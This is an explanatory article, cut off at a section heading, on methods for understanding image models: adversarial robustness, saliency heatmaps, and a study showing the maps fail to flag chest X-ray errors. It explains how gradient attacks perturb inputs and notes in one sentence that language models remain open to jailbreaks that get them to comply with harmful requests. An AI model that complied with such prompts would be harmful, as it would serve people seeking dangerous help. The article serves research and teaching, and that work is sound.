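# Methods for understanding how machine-learning models behave, beyond adversarial robustness

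## What does adversarial robustness measure, and what does it miss?

A machine-learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. To build one that recognises pneumonia, a developer collects chest X-rays with their diagnoses and runs a training procedure, which adjusts millions of internal numbers (the weights) until the program's outputs match the diagnoses on most of the images. Reading the weights reveals very little about what the model will do, so researchers have built other tools for finding out. Some expose the model's internal calculations, while others measure its performance on difficult data or estimate how often it will fail in use. One of the best-known measures is adversarial robustness, which is how often a model stays correct when somebody makes the most damaging small change to its input. This measure is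 precise, but it leaves out most of what a hospital would want to know about a model.

Statisticians call the source of a set of examples a distribution. For X-rays, the source might be particular hospitals, with their scanners and mix of patients. The training distribution is the source of the examples used in training. Developers usually set aside some examples from this source before training and test the model on them later. The share it gets right is its ordinary test accuracy, which the robustness literature calls clean accuracy. This is an in-distribution test, because the test and training images come from the same source. X-rays from a different hospital are out-of-distribution, and the difference between the two sources is a distribution shift. A model that scores well on in-distribution images may still score poorly on out-of-distribution ones.

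A model computes long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations, as it turns an input into an output. The activations at any one stage are a representation of the input. An investigator with black-box access can only submit inputs and see outputs, like a customer of an online service. White-box access also lets them see the weights and activations, which helps both people who study a model and people who attack it.

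### Robust accuracy

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Researchers have never agreed on one definition. Goodfellow (2018), who coined the term, prefers a broader one that includes any input an attacker designed to cause a mistake, however large the change. Most measurements use the narrower definition because limiting the size of the change makes failures countable.

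Take a classifier *f*, an input *x* with correct label *y*, and a limit ε on how far any single input variable (one pixel, say) may move. Robust accuracy is the probability that no permitted change produces an error:

$$A_{\text{rob}}(\varepsilon)=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\,f(x+\delta)=y\ \text{ for every }\delta\text{ with }\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon\,\big]$$

Here *D* is the test distribution and ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any one variable. The permitted inputs form a small region around *x*, called a ball. With ε = 0 the formula gives ordinary accuracy. A common limit for small photographs is 8/255, or eight steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. Some researchers instead limit the length of the change (the ℓ2 norm) or the sum of the absolute changes to each variable (ℓ1), and the choice matters.

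Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, point out that an exact answer means solving an NP-hard problem, one with no known efficient solution, for each test input. Evaluators can't try every point in the ball either, so they run attacks. A typical white-box attack computes how the model's error would change with each pixel, moves all the pixels a little in the direction that increases the error, pulls the result back inside the ball and repeats. An input counts as a failure if the attack finds a mistake. A stronger attack might find mistakes that this one missed, so the measured accuracy is an upper limit on the true accuracy under attack. The public leaderboard *RobustBench* uses AutoAttack, a set of white-box and black-box attacks, and its maintainers invite outsiders to try stronger ones where the reported accuracy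 looks too high.

The most widely used defence is adversarial training, which runs an attack during training and fits the model's weights to the altered inputs instead of the clean ones.

### A marker in the corner of the X-ray

Suppose X-rays from the training hospital carry a marker, perhaps a printed tag from the ward that handles severe cases. The marker agrees with the diagnosis 95% of the time. The images also contain a true sign of disease, which agrees with the diagnosis 80% of the time. Let the diagnosis, marker and sign each be +1 or −1, and suppose half the patients are ill.

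A classifier that reads only the marker scores 95% at this hospital, even under any change smaller than one, because a change that small cannot make +1 negative. Its robust accuracy therefore equals its ordinary accuracy, which is the highest robust accuracy it can have. At a second hospital, where the marker is unrelated to the diagnosis, the same classifier scores 50%. A classifier that reads the true sign would score 80% at both hospitals.

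Training would not have found the better classifier either, even with both variables available. If the two variables' errors are independent, only the marker is right in 0.95 × 0.20 = 19% of cases, and only the sign is right in 0.05 × 0.80 = 4%. The most accurate rule at the training hospital therefore always follows the marker. This is a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but need not hold elsewhere. Neither ordinary nor robust accuracy reveals it.

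The problem is worse if the true sign is faint. Suppose it takes the values +0.1 and −0.1 and agrees with the diagnosis 99% of the time, and an attacker can make changes of up to 0.2. The attacker can then reverse the sign in every patient's data, so a classifier that uses it has a robust accuracy of zero, while the marker classifier keeps its 95%. A developer who optimises for robustness will therefore discard the true sign and rely on the marker.

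The example is artificial, but the problem is not. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, cite models for pneumonia and COVID-19 that relied on hospital-specific markers and did poorly at new hospitals. They also worked out when adversarial training makes such reliance stronger. For a linear model with weights θ, which predicts a number *Y* from inputs *X*, the worst permitted change turns the squared error into

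$$\big(|Y-\langle X,\theta\rangle|+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q\big)^2$$

so the attacker gains ε times the size of the weights. How to measure that size depends on the attacker's limit. Under an ℓ2 limit it is the ordinary length of the weight vector, and splitting a weight of 1 evenly over two variables cuts the length from 1 to about 0.71. Training therefore has a reason to bring in spurious variables simply to spread the load. Under a limit on each variable separately, the size is the plain sum of the weights, which stays at 1 however one splits it. Spreading then gains nothing, unless the spurious variable has a larger scale than the true one and so needs less weight for the same effect, as in the case of the faint sign.

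Moayeri and colleagues then tested twenty adversarially trained image classifiers on five benchmarks. These models depended on image backgrounds more than ordinary models did, and the effect was larger for training with the ℓ2 limit. But in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) found that training on inputs with small per-variable changes can reduce reliance on a spurious correlation when that correlation is only moderate. When the correlation was very strong, this helped only if the true signal was easier to separate than the spurious one. Their evidence comes from linear theory and synthetic data, so it qualifies the earlier result more than it overturns it.

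### The exchange of 2019

In 2019, researchers argued publicly about how adversarial examples relate to failures like the hospital marker. The argument began when *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed that models are vulnerable because they use patterns that really do predict the label but that a tiny change can reverse. Many researchers had previously treated adversarial examples as accidents, caused by too little data or by odd geometry in spaces with thousands of dimensions.

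"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function *f* that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With labels *y* of ±1, a feature is useful if the average of *y·f(x)* is positive, and robustly useful if that average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each input. A useful feature that is not robustly useful is called non-robust.

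In their most striking experiment, they changed each training picture slightly until an ordinary classifier took it for another class, then labelled it as that class. For example, a picture of a dog with invisible changes was labelled as a cat. To a person the dataset looked mislabelled, yet a new model trained on it did well on untouched, correctly labelled test pictures. The invisible changes must therefore have carried real information about the classes. In a companion experiment, they rebuilt the training pictures to keep mainly the features that a robust model used, and ordinary training on those pictures produced a fairly robust model.

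Under the same definitions, the hospital marker has a usefulness of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, and an attacker with limit ε can lower that only to 0.90 − ε. For any small limit, the marker is therefore a robust feature, and a more useful one than the true sign, whose usefulness is 0.60 before any attack. "Robust" in this sense means hard to reverse with a small change, so a robust feature may be medically irrelevant or unlikely to stay predictive next year.

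Justin Gilmer and Dan Hendrycks made a broader version of this point in a comment for the online journal Distill. They argued that the finding was a special case of something researchers who study distribution shift already accepted: models pick up superficial patterns and fail when those patterns change. Searching for the worst such change produces an adversarial example. Gilmer and Hendrycks wanted researchers to stop concentrating on tiny perturbations and build harder, more varied tests.

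Gilmer had co-written two studies that supported the case. Ford and colleagues showed that errors under random noise imply that adversarial examples lie nearby. If a linear classifier makes errors at rate μ when noise of standard deviation σ is added to an image, the nearest error lies at distance −σΦ⁻¹(μ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For μ = 1% and σ = 0.1, that distance is 0.23. In an image with 3,072 values, a typical noisy copy lies 5.54 away, more than twenty times as far. The neural networks they tested came close to this relation, so a small error rate under noise was enough to explain why adversarial examples are so close to ordinary images. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) filtered photographs to leave only fine detail that was almost invisible to people. Models trained and tested on the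 filtered images still reached 50% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes.

The best-known figures in Gilmer and Hendrycks's comment are that adversarial training cut accuracy on foggy images from 85.7% to 55.3%. They cited the wrong figures. In the table by Ford and colleagues, those numbers are for the most severe loss of contrast on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The mistake doesn't weaken their argument, because adversarial training cut accuracy slightly more on images with the most severe fog, from 76.6% to 44.2%. Averaged over five levels of fog, accuracy fell from 90.4% to 72.7%.

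Some of that fall is not specific to fog, because adversarial training also lowered accuracy on clean images in Yin and colleagues' measurements, from 96.3% to 87.3%. They attribute the rest to the scale of the changes in the image. Noise alters an image from one pixel to the next, whereas fog and low contrast alter it gradually across large areas. Adversarial training makes a model less sensitive to fine detail and more dependent on broad patterns, which helps with noise and hurts with fog. This explanation is incomplete, though, because training on artificial noise with the same spread of scales as fog made performance in simulated fog even worse.

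Adversarial training had mixed effects on accuracy under corruption. Across all the types of corruption in that benchmark, average accuracy rose from 77% to 81%. But the benchmark's summary score, which compares errors with those of an ordinary model for each type of corruption, got worse by 8%, because it gives more weight to types on which the ordinary model made few errors. Which measure is more appropriate depends on the kinds of corruption one expects. A later comparison of 204 image models examined whether robustness to one kind of change carries over to others.

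In their reply in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues agreed that changes within a small ball are a very small part of what models ought to withstand. They also said they had never meant to claim that adversarial examples cannot be bugs, or that the dataset alone causes them. They maintained that some adversarial examples exploit patterns that help on new data, so removing overfitting and other defects will not remove them all. Their experiments had been designed to test this claim, which seems right and is compatible with nearly everything Gilmer and Hendrycks said. The remaining disagreement was about where researchers should spend their time. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps both explanations, separating attacks that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of one set of weights.

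### Where robustness stands in 2025 and 2026

*Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes small-ball robustness as a toy problem, but one that is still largely unsolved. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 adversarially trained classifiers with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, the most robust model classifies 93.6% of clean images correctly and 75.28% under attack with the 8/255 limit, while the best ordinary model reaches 99.5% on clean images. On ImageNet, with half that limit, thirty robust models average 73.1% on clean images and 46.7% under attack. Their clean accuracy is about 8.5 points lower than that of ordinary models of the same design.

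A model can be adversarially robust without categorizing images as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested four leading ImageNet classifiers with robust accuracies between 42% and 62%. They used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures on which two of the classifiers confidently disagreed, with one answering "lion" and the other "race car", for example. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each classifier matched people's choices about half the time (48.6% to 51.3%) on the pictures where it was one of the two that disagreed, whereas the majority choice of the other participants matched a person's choices at least 85% of the time.

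The four scores had to average about 50% whatever people chose, because exactly one of the two classifiers agrees with any given human answer. The scores do show that no classifier agreed with people clearly more often than the others. A better test of the general claim comes from 17 other robust models that were not used to make the pictures. These models agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

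Limiting attackers to small changes in the input doesn't make sense for language models. The limit is reasonable for images because a photograph with slightly altered pixels still shows the same animal. But a request for dangerous instructions is a problem in any wording, so Rando and colleagues find no comparable limit for attacks on language models. They also find no simple way to count errors, since people must judge whether a reply is harmful. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that language models remain vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with harmful requests, and that tests designed to find failures before release regularly miss them.

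Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) complained in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that papers on defences mostly studied abstract games unrelated to any specific security concern. Researchers still use the small ball of allowed perturbations because it lets them compare methods cleanly. Resistance to perturbations inside the ball is necessary for security but far from sufficient.

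### Four things to want from a tool

Someone deciding whether to use the X-ray model could want any of four things, and a tool that provides one may be useless for the others.

A doctor who disputes a model's diagnosis wants to know whether the model relied on a marker in the image or on the true sign of disease. The doctor cannot tell which from the model's robust accuracy. Adversarial training does, however, change how heatmaps look to people, and heatmaps are the usual way to picture a model's reasons.

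A second hospital considering buying the model wants to predict how it will behave on new inputs. Knowing the cause helps but isn't enough, because the marker classifier's accuracy at the second hospital depends on how often the marker agrees with the diagnosis there, and someone has to measure that.

A regulator wants a model's failure rate, perhaps for one group of patients or for an error too rare to appear in an ordinary test set. Robust accuracy measures the share of inputs on which a determined attacker, who can change each input only up to a fixed limit, would fail to cause an error. It does not measure how often the model will make mistakes on patients.

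The radiologist on duty wants to know when a particular diagnosis is likely to be wrong. At the training hospital, the marker classifier could report 95% confidence in every diagnosis, and over a year 95% of them would be correct, but the radiologist couldn't use those confidence scores to tell which patients had been misdiagnosed.

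## Can a heatmap show why a model made a decision?

A doctor who disputes a model's diagnosis will usually get a heatmap, also called a saliency map, which colours the parts of the X-ray that contributed most to the output. An attribution method produces the heatmap by scoring each input variable (each pixel, in an image) for its contribution. If the colour is on the ward's marker instead of the lungs, the doctor has a good reason to distrust the diagnosis, provided that the scores reflect what the model computed. There are several attribution methods, and they can give different scores for the same decision.

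### How the scores are computed

The simplest score is the gradient. If *F(x)* is the model's output, the score of variable *i* is ∂*F*/∂*xᵢ*, the rate at which the output changes when that variable changes slightly and the others stay fixed. A common variant, gradient times input, multiplies this rate by the variable's value. For a linear model, this product is exactly the amount the variable adds to the output.

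Both scores break down where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, so *x* gets no credit, even though it is the only input. Their alternative, integrated gradients, needs a baseline *x′*, an input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input and averages the gradient along the way:

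$$\text{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The scores then add up to *F(x)* − *F(x′)*, a property that researchers call completeness.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. One starts with every variable missing, adds them one at a time and notes how much the output changes as each arrives. The change depends on which variables arrived earlier, so the Shapley value is the average over all possible orders:

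$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

*N* is the set of all *n* variables, and *v(S)* is the output when only the variables in *S* are known. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed a version called SHAP, in which *v(S)* is the model's average output given the known values. They proved that SHAP's scores are the only additive ones that meet three conditions: the scores add up to the output, missing variables score zero, and a variable's score never falls when the model changes so that the variable contributes at least as much in every combination. The number of combinations doubles with each extra variable, so software has to estimate the sum from samples. It often also treats the variables as independent, which can produce combinations of values that no real patient would have.

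LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, needs only black-box access. It divides an image into patches of similar pixels, greys out random sets of patches and records the model's output for each altered image. It then fits a simple linear model *g* to those outputs:

$$\min_g\ \sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2+\Omega(g)$$

In this formula, *z* is an altered image, *z′* lists which patches remain, π gives more weight to images closer to the original, and Ω limits how many patches the explanation may use. The coefficients of *g* are the scores.

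Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, uses the inside of a convolutional network, a common type of image model that scans pictures with small filters. The last layer of filters produces a stack of coarse grids *Aᵏ*, each of which records where some pattern appears. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the score for a class, *yᶜ*, over the *Z* cells of each grid to get a weight for that grid. It then adds up the weighted grids and drops the negative values:

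$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L^c=\max\Big(0,\ \sum_k\alpha_k^cA^k\Big)$$

The grids in their networks were 14 cells wide and 14 high, so a Grad-CAM map shows a rough region and no fine detail.

### Why the methods disagree

The methods can give different results even for a single multiplication. One example is *F* = *x₁x₂* at the point (2, 3), where the output is 6, with a baseline of zero for both variables.

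| Method | Score for *x₁* | Score for *x₂* | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Gradient times input | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Integrated gradients | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Shapley values | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The gradient for *x₁* is 3 because the function multiplies *x₁* by *x₂*, which is 3. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives 3 × 2 for *x₁* and 2 × 3 for *x₂*, so each gets credit for the whole product and the total is twice the output. With integrated gradients, the gradient for *x₁* grows from 0 to 3 along the line from the baseline to the input. It averages 1.5, so *x₁* gets 1.5 × 2 = 3. The gradient for *x₂* averages 1, so *x₂* gets 1 × 3 = 3. With Shapley values, the variable added first contributes nothing because the other is still zero, and the variable added second contributes all 6. Each is second in half the orders, so each gets 3.

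All of these results are calculated correctly. The gradient describes the effect of a small change from the current point, whereas integrated gradients and Shapley values divide up the whole difference from the baseline. The two variables produce the 6 together, so any division of it is partly a convention. A reader who saw two scores of 3 would probably not guess that setting either variable to zero would remove all 6.

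The scores also depend on the user's choices. Moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 1) changes both integrated gradients and Shapley values to (2, 3). If LIME treats each variable as present or absent and weights all four combinations equally, its coefficients are 3 and 3, but they approach 6 and 6 as it concentrates the weight near the original input. Integrated gradients and Shapley values can also differ from each other. For the smaller of *x₁* and *x₂* at (1, 3), with a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients give *x₁* all the credit, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one of these answers is "somewhat subjective".

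People may also want different things from the same map. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the question "why husky?" from "why husky and not shih-tzu?". Fur texture might settle the choice between two breeds but be irrelevant to whether the animal is a dog or a cat. Researchers usually test a map by deleting the highlighted pixels and measuring how far the score for one class falls. This doesn't measure whether those pixels distinguish that class from a particular alternative.

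### Tests of whether a map reflects the model

Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out another weakness of deleting pixels. The score may fall simply because the network has never seen an image with holes in it. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, avoided this problem by damaging the model instead of the image. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output backwards, and redrew the map after each step. A map that explains what the network learned should change a great deal.

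The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed as more of the network was randomized. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced nearly the same map however much of the network was random. Its maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without any training. With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the signs of the scores became unrelated to the original ones almost immediately, but a person could still make out the bird in the picture because both methods multiply by the input. In a second check, the researchers trained networks on shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorize individual examples. An analyst could still have mistaken some of the resulting maps for real explanations.

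But the results of these checks depend on the images used. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), researchers put several objects in one image and trained models to classify just one of them. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the check, and its maps highlighted the right object. Methods may therefore have failed the original check partly because the images contained only one thing to highlight.

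Passing the check shows that a map depends on the weights, but the map may still not be enough to work out what the model would do. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a strong version of this for methods that are complete and linear, which include SHAP and integrated gradients. "Linear" here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each variable, each variable's score depends only on its own function.

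In the simplest case, with one variable, completeness alone fixes the score at *F(x)* − *F(x′)*. Suppose two models both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. Between those points, the first model's output rises steadily, while the second's climbs to 2 and is still falling at the input. The variable scores 1 in both models, but increasing it slightly from the input would raise the first model's output and lower the second's. The user wants to know how the model behaves near the input, but the score depends on its output at a distant baseline.

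The general theorem rests on two assumptions. The baseline must include values outside the neighbourhood that the user cares about, as a black image normally does. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside the neighbourhood with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it, and neural networks of moderate size meet this condition. Then, for any rule that uses the scores to decide between two kinds of local behaviour,

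$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

where sensitivity and specificity are the rule's worst-case rates of correct answers for the two kinds. Flipping a coin does equally well. The plain gradient escapes the theorem, but only for very small changes to the input.

The models that training produces may not resemble the worst case over all possible models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, then used the scores to predict whether increasing a variable would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to that variable at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every test. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, but every method was close to chance on images. The image experiments scored single pixels, while people read heatmaps by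 region, so the results are weaker evidence about maps of whole regions.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) plays down the theorem, calling it unsurprising that a linear summary cannot capture a very complicated model, and proves that attribution also fails for very simple functions with a single group of correlated variables. The criticism of the theorem seems unfair, since its proof also uses simple counterexamples. The paper's proposal to score groups of variables instead of single ones is more useful. In the multiplication example, the pair would get a score of 6, which would not have to be divided between the two variables.

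Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and querying the model directly until the answer is clear. In their example, about 20,000 queries are enough to tell whether any of ten watermark pixels affects the output, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%. A doctor who already suspects the marker could have someone cover it and rerun the model.

### What people learn from heatmaps

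Researchers often assume that a more accurate heatmap will help people understand the model better. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 200 people, using a task they couldn't solve with common sense. Participants saw a jagged line with a heatmap over it and predicted whether an AI would put the line in class A or class B. One particular peak meant A and one particular valley meant B, but the rest of the line had random peaks and valleys of similar size. Instead of a real model, the researchers used a rule they had written themselves, so they knew where a correct heatmap belonged and could shift it by an exact amount. Participants had 20 practice rounds with feedback, then 20 test rounds without it.

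| Overlap of the heatmap with the correct region | Average accuracy (chance is 50%) | People who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Participants' accuracy fell clearly between 85% and 70% overlap but did not clearly fall between 70% and 55%, and the study was too small to settle whether 100% is better than 85%. A developer who improves a map from 55% to 70% may therefore not help its users. With fully correct maps, some people did very well and others stayed near chance, perhaps because the heatmap showed where to look but not what to look for. People's ratings of the explanations tracked their accuracy only when the maps were fully correct, which is a problem because users normally can't check whether a map is correct.

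Ratings are nevertheless a common way to judge maps, including those from adversarially trained models. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, found that adversarial training concentrates the scores on fewer pixels and makes the maps steadier when someone adds noise to the image. But the maps became less stable by another measure, which compares the change in the map with the change in the model's output. Slightly blurring the network's internal grids during adversarial training recovered some of that stability.

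The researchers then showed gradient maps to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision and asked them to rate, from one to five, how much they agreed that they trusted the model's classification. The average was 2.02 for ordinary models, 3.08 for adversarially trained ones and 3.14 with blurring added. But adversarial training had cut accuracy on clean images from 90.9% to 80.5% on CIFAR-10, and by ten points on the other dataset in the survey. The students had only the maps to go on, and they gave more trust to the models that made about twice as many mistakes on ordinary images because those models' cleaner maps looked more convincing.

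### The chest X-ray study

Hospitals would like to use heatmaps as a safeguard, on the theory that a radiologist will notice when a model has relied on the wrong part of an image. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) reports a large test of whether the maps contain the information a radiologist would need to do this.

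They trained two classifiers on X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center in the United States. One was a convolutional network and the other a vision transformer, which divides an image into square patches and learns how they relate. They tested both on new patients from the NIH and at two outside sites, Stanford Hospital and a pair of hospitals in Hanoi. Each model made up to twelve decisions per X-ray, one for each possible finding, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart, and 303,768 decisions in total. Between 47% and 66% of the findings reported by the models were false positives, depending on the model and site.

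The maps often missed the area radiologists had marked. For 520 findings at Stanford, the hottest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the marked area 57.5% of the time for the convolutional network and 38.1% for the transformer. Radiologists who picked a single point hit the area 88.8% of the time. A miss does not prove that the map was wrong about the model, because the model may have relied on something else in the image.

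The main test was whether a map could warn of an error. For each map, the researchers calculated a score by dividing the share of the attribution that fell on the chest by the share of the image that the chest occupied. A score of 1 means the attribution was no more concentrated on the chest than elsewhere. They then calculated the AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen correct finding has a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance. At the NIH, the AUROC was 0.484 for the convolutional network and 0.524 for the transformer. At Stanford, neither model's AUROC was distinguishable from chance. The only clearly useful result was 0.618, for the convolutional network in Hanoi. The model's own confidence, which has its own problems on new data, had an AUROC between 0.61 and 0.69.

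A weak signal can still help when combined with a better one, so Chapagai and colleagues fitted an error detector to NIH patients using the model's confidence, with and without the map score. Adding the map score raised the AUROC by no more than 0.011 at any site, even at the top of the confidence intervals. For the convolutional network in Hanoi, it lowered the AUROC by 0.023.

It did harm in Hanoi because the relation between map and correctness had reversed. Among NIH patients with similar confidence scores, findings with maps more concentrated on the chest were slightly more likely to be wrong, so the detector learned to treat concentration as a sign of error. In Hanoi, concentrated maps went with correct findings. LIME and SHAP maps showed the same reversal, so it was not specific to Grad-CAM. Most of the reversal probably came from the mix of cases. Within a single type of finding,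 the maps were close to uninformative at both sites, but the hospitals differed in which findings the model reported and how often each was wrong. Refitting the detector with labels from Hanoi corrected the direction but gave no reliable improvement for reported findings. Local labels did help to detect missed findings at the outside sites, with gains of up to 0.052.

The Grad-CAM maps had passed the randomisation check. When the researchers randomised the final layer of each network, the new maps had almost no correlation with the old ones. The maps therefore depended on what the models had learned, but they still did not reveal the errors.

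The structure of the convolutional network helps explain why. The network averages each of its final grids and adds up the averages with fixed weights, so the values in its Grad-CAM map, before the negative ones are dropped, sum to the class score apart from a constant. The map therefore shows how the evidence behind the score is spread over the image. A confident false positive arises from strong apparent evidence of disease, which is normally in the chest, as it is for a true positive. Selvaraju and colleagues saw something similar in 2016 when they altered a photograph of a dog and a cat until a network was more than 99.99% certain that it showed an airliner. The Grad-CAM maps for "dog" and "cat" still highlighted the animals. They presented this as robustness to adversarial noise, but it also means that a map can look sensible even when the network's output is absurd.

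The study measured only one rather crude property of the maps. A map can lie entirely on the chest and still highlight the wrong part of the lung. No radiologists judged the maps, so an expert might see a useful sign in them that the measure missed. Even so, anyone who wants to use heatmaps as a warning now has to identify such a sign and show that it works at more than one hospital.

A simpler problem, which heatmaps would not have revealed, did more obvious damage. A model reports a finding when its score passes a threshold, and the researchers had set the thresholds with NIH data. At Stanford, the convolutional network's detection rate fell from 42.4% to 0.8% for oedema (fluid in the lungs) and from 40.9% to 13.6% for enlarged hearts. The transformer detected no oedema. The convolutional network still ranked patients well on both findings, with AUROCs above 0.82, so a hospital could recover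 many of the lost detections by resetting the thresholds on a local sample.

### Heatmaps as a source of hypotheses

Heatmaps have been more useful when people used them to form a suspicion and then checked it another way. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Before seeing any explanations, 10 trusted the model and 12 suggested that it might be using the snow. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow. No comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so some of the change may have come from extra time to think. But people recognise snow at once and know that it is irrelevant, unlike the jagged lines in the study by Baer and colleagues.

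The same researchers examined a text classifier that separated posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy. LIME highlighted the word "Posting", which comes from the message headers. The word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. On web pages about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was 57.3%. A version trained on cleaned data scored 88.6% on the original test and 69.0% on the web pages.

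Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM, a heatmap method, to examine a model that told doctors from nurses in photographs and scored 82% when they tested it. The heatmaps highlighted faces and hair, which made them suspect that the model was using gender. They counted the training images and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the total the same, the retrained model scored 90% on a more balanced test set. The counts and the retraining confirmed their suspicion, but they might not have thought to check gender without the heatmaps.

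Researchers have also used gradient attribution to recover rules they had deliberately planted in models. But a heatmap doesn't show which pattern the model found in the highlighted region. If a nurse's face is highlighted, the model could be responding to long hair, make-up or the collar of a uniform at the edge of the region.

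## What can pictures of a model's internal features show?

Feature visualisation is meant to show which pattern a model has found, which a heatmap leaves open. The investigator chooses an internal feature, meaning a unit or direction in the model's representation that responds to some pattern, and has a computer generate an image that activates it strongly. If the image for a unit in the X-ray model showed the ward's marker, the developer would have good reason to suspect that the model uses the marker, but would need another experiment to find out whether it does.

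### Drawing an image for one unit

If *f(x)* is the unit's activation for an image *x*, the computer searches for

$$x^*=\arg\max_x\ \big[f(x)-\lambda R(x)\big]$$

where *R(x)* is a penalty that grows as the image becomes less natural, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. In a convolutional network, a unit is usually one filter, with its responses averaged over the whole image. To draw a picture for a direction *v* instead, one sets *f(x)* = *v·g(x)*, where *g(x)* is the list of activations at the chosen layer.

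The search starts from random noise and changes the pixels in small steps to raise the objective. A white-box attack also changes pixels in small steps, but to raise the model's error. Without a penalty, the search produces images that resemble adversarial examples. For example, in *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) got images this way that were full of fine, meaningless patterns the network responded to strongly.

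Several methods can reduce noise in pictures of a model's internal features. One is to penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, although this also discourages real edges. Another is to shift, rotate or rescale the image at random before each optimisation step, so that only patterns that survive these changes build up. A third is to search only among images from a generator trained on real photographs. This gives the most realistic pictures but makes it hard to tell what came from the model under study and what came from the generator.

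A simpler method is to run the model on a large collection of photographs and look at the ones that activate the unit most. These top-activating examples often show more variety than a single optimised picture, but they can't separate things that usually occur together. If a unit's top examples are all dogs' faces, the unit might respond to the whole face or only to the eyes. Olah and colleagues argued that optimisation can separate the cause of a response from things that usually occur with it.

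In the researchers' own examples, optimised images worked best alongside the photographs that activated a unit most strongly. One unit's optimised image had eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. The researchers then optimised several images at once, with an extra term that rewarded differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, which suggested that the unit responded to fur. The photographs were broadly consistent with this, and one showed a spoon with the texture and colour of dog fur. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and cars. Because of units like this, researchers now often look for meaningful directions in a model's activations instead of studying single units, for example with sparse autoencoders.

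### Predicting a unit's response

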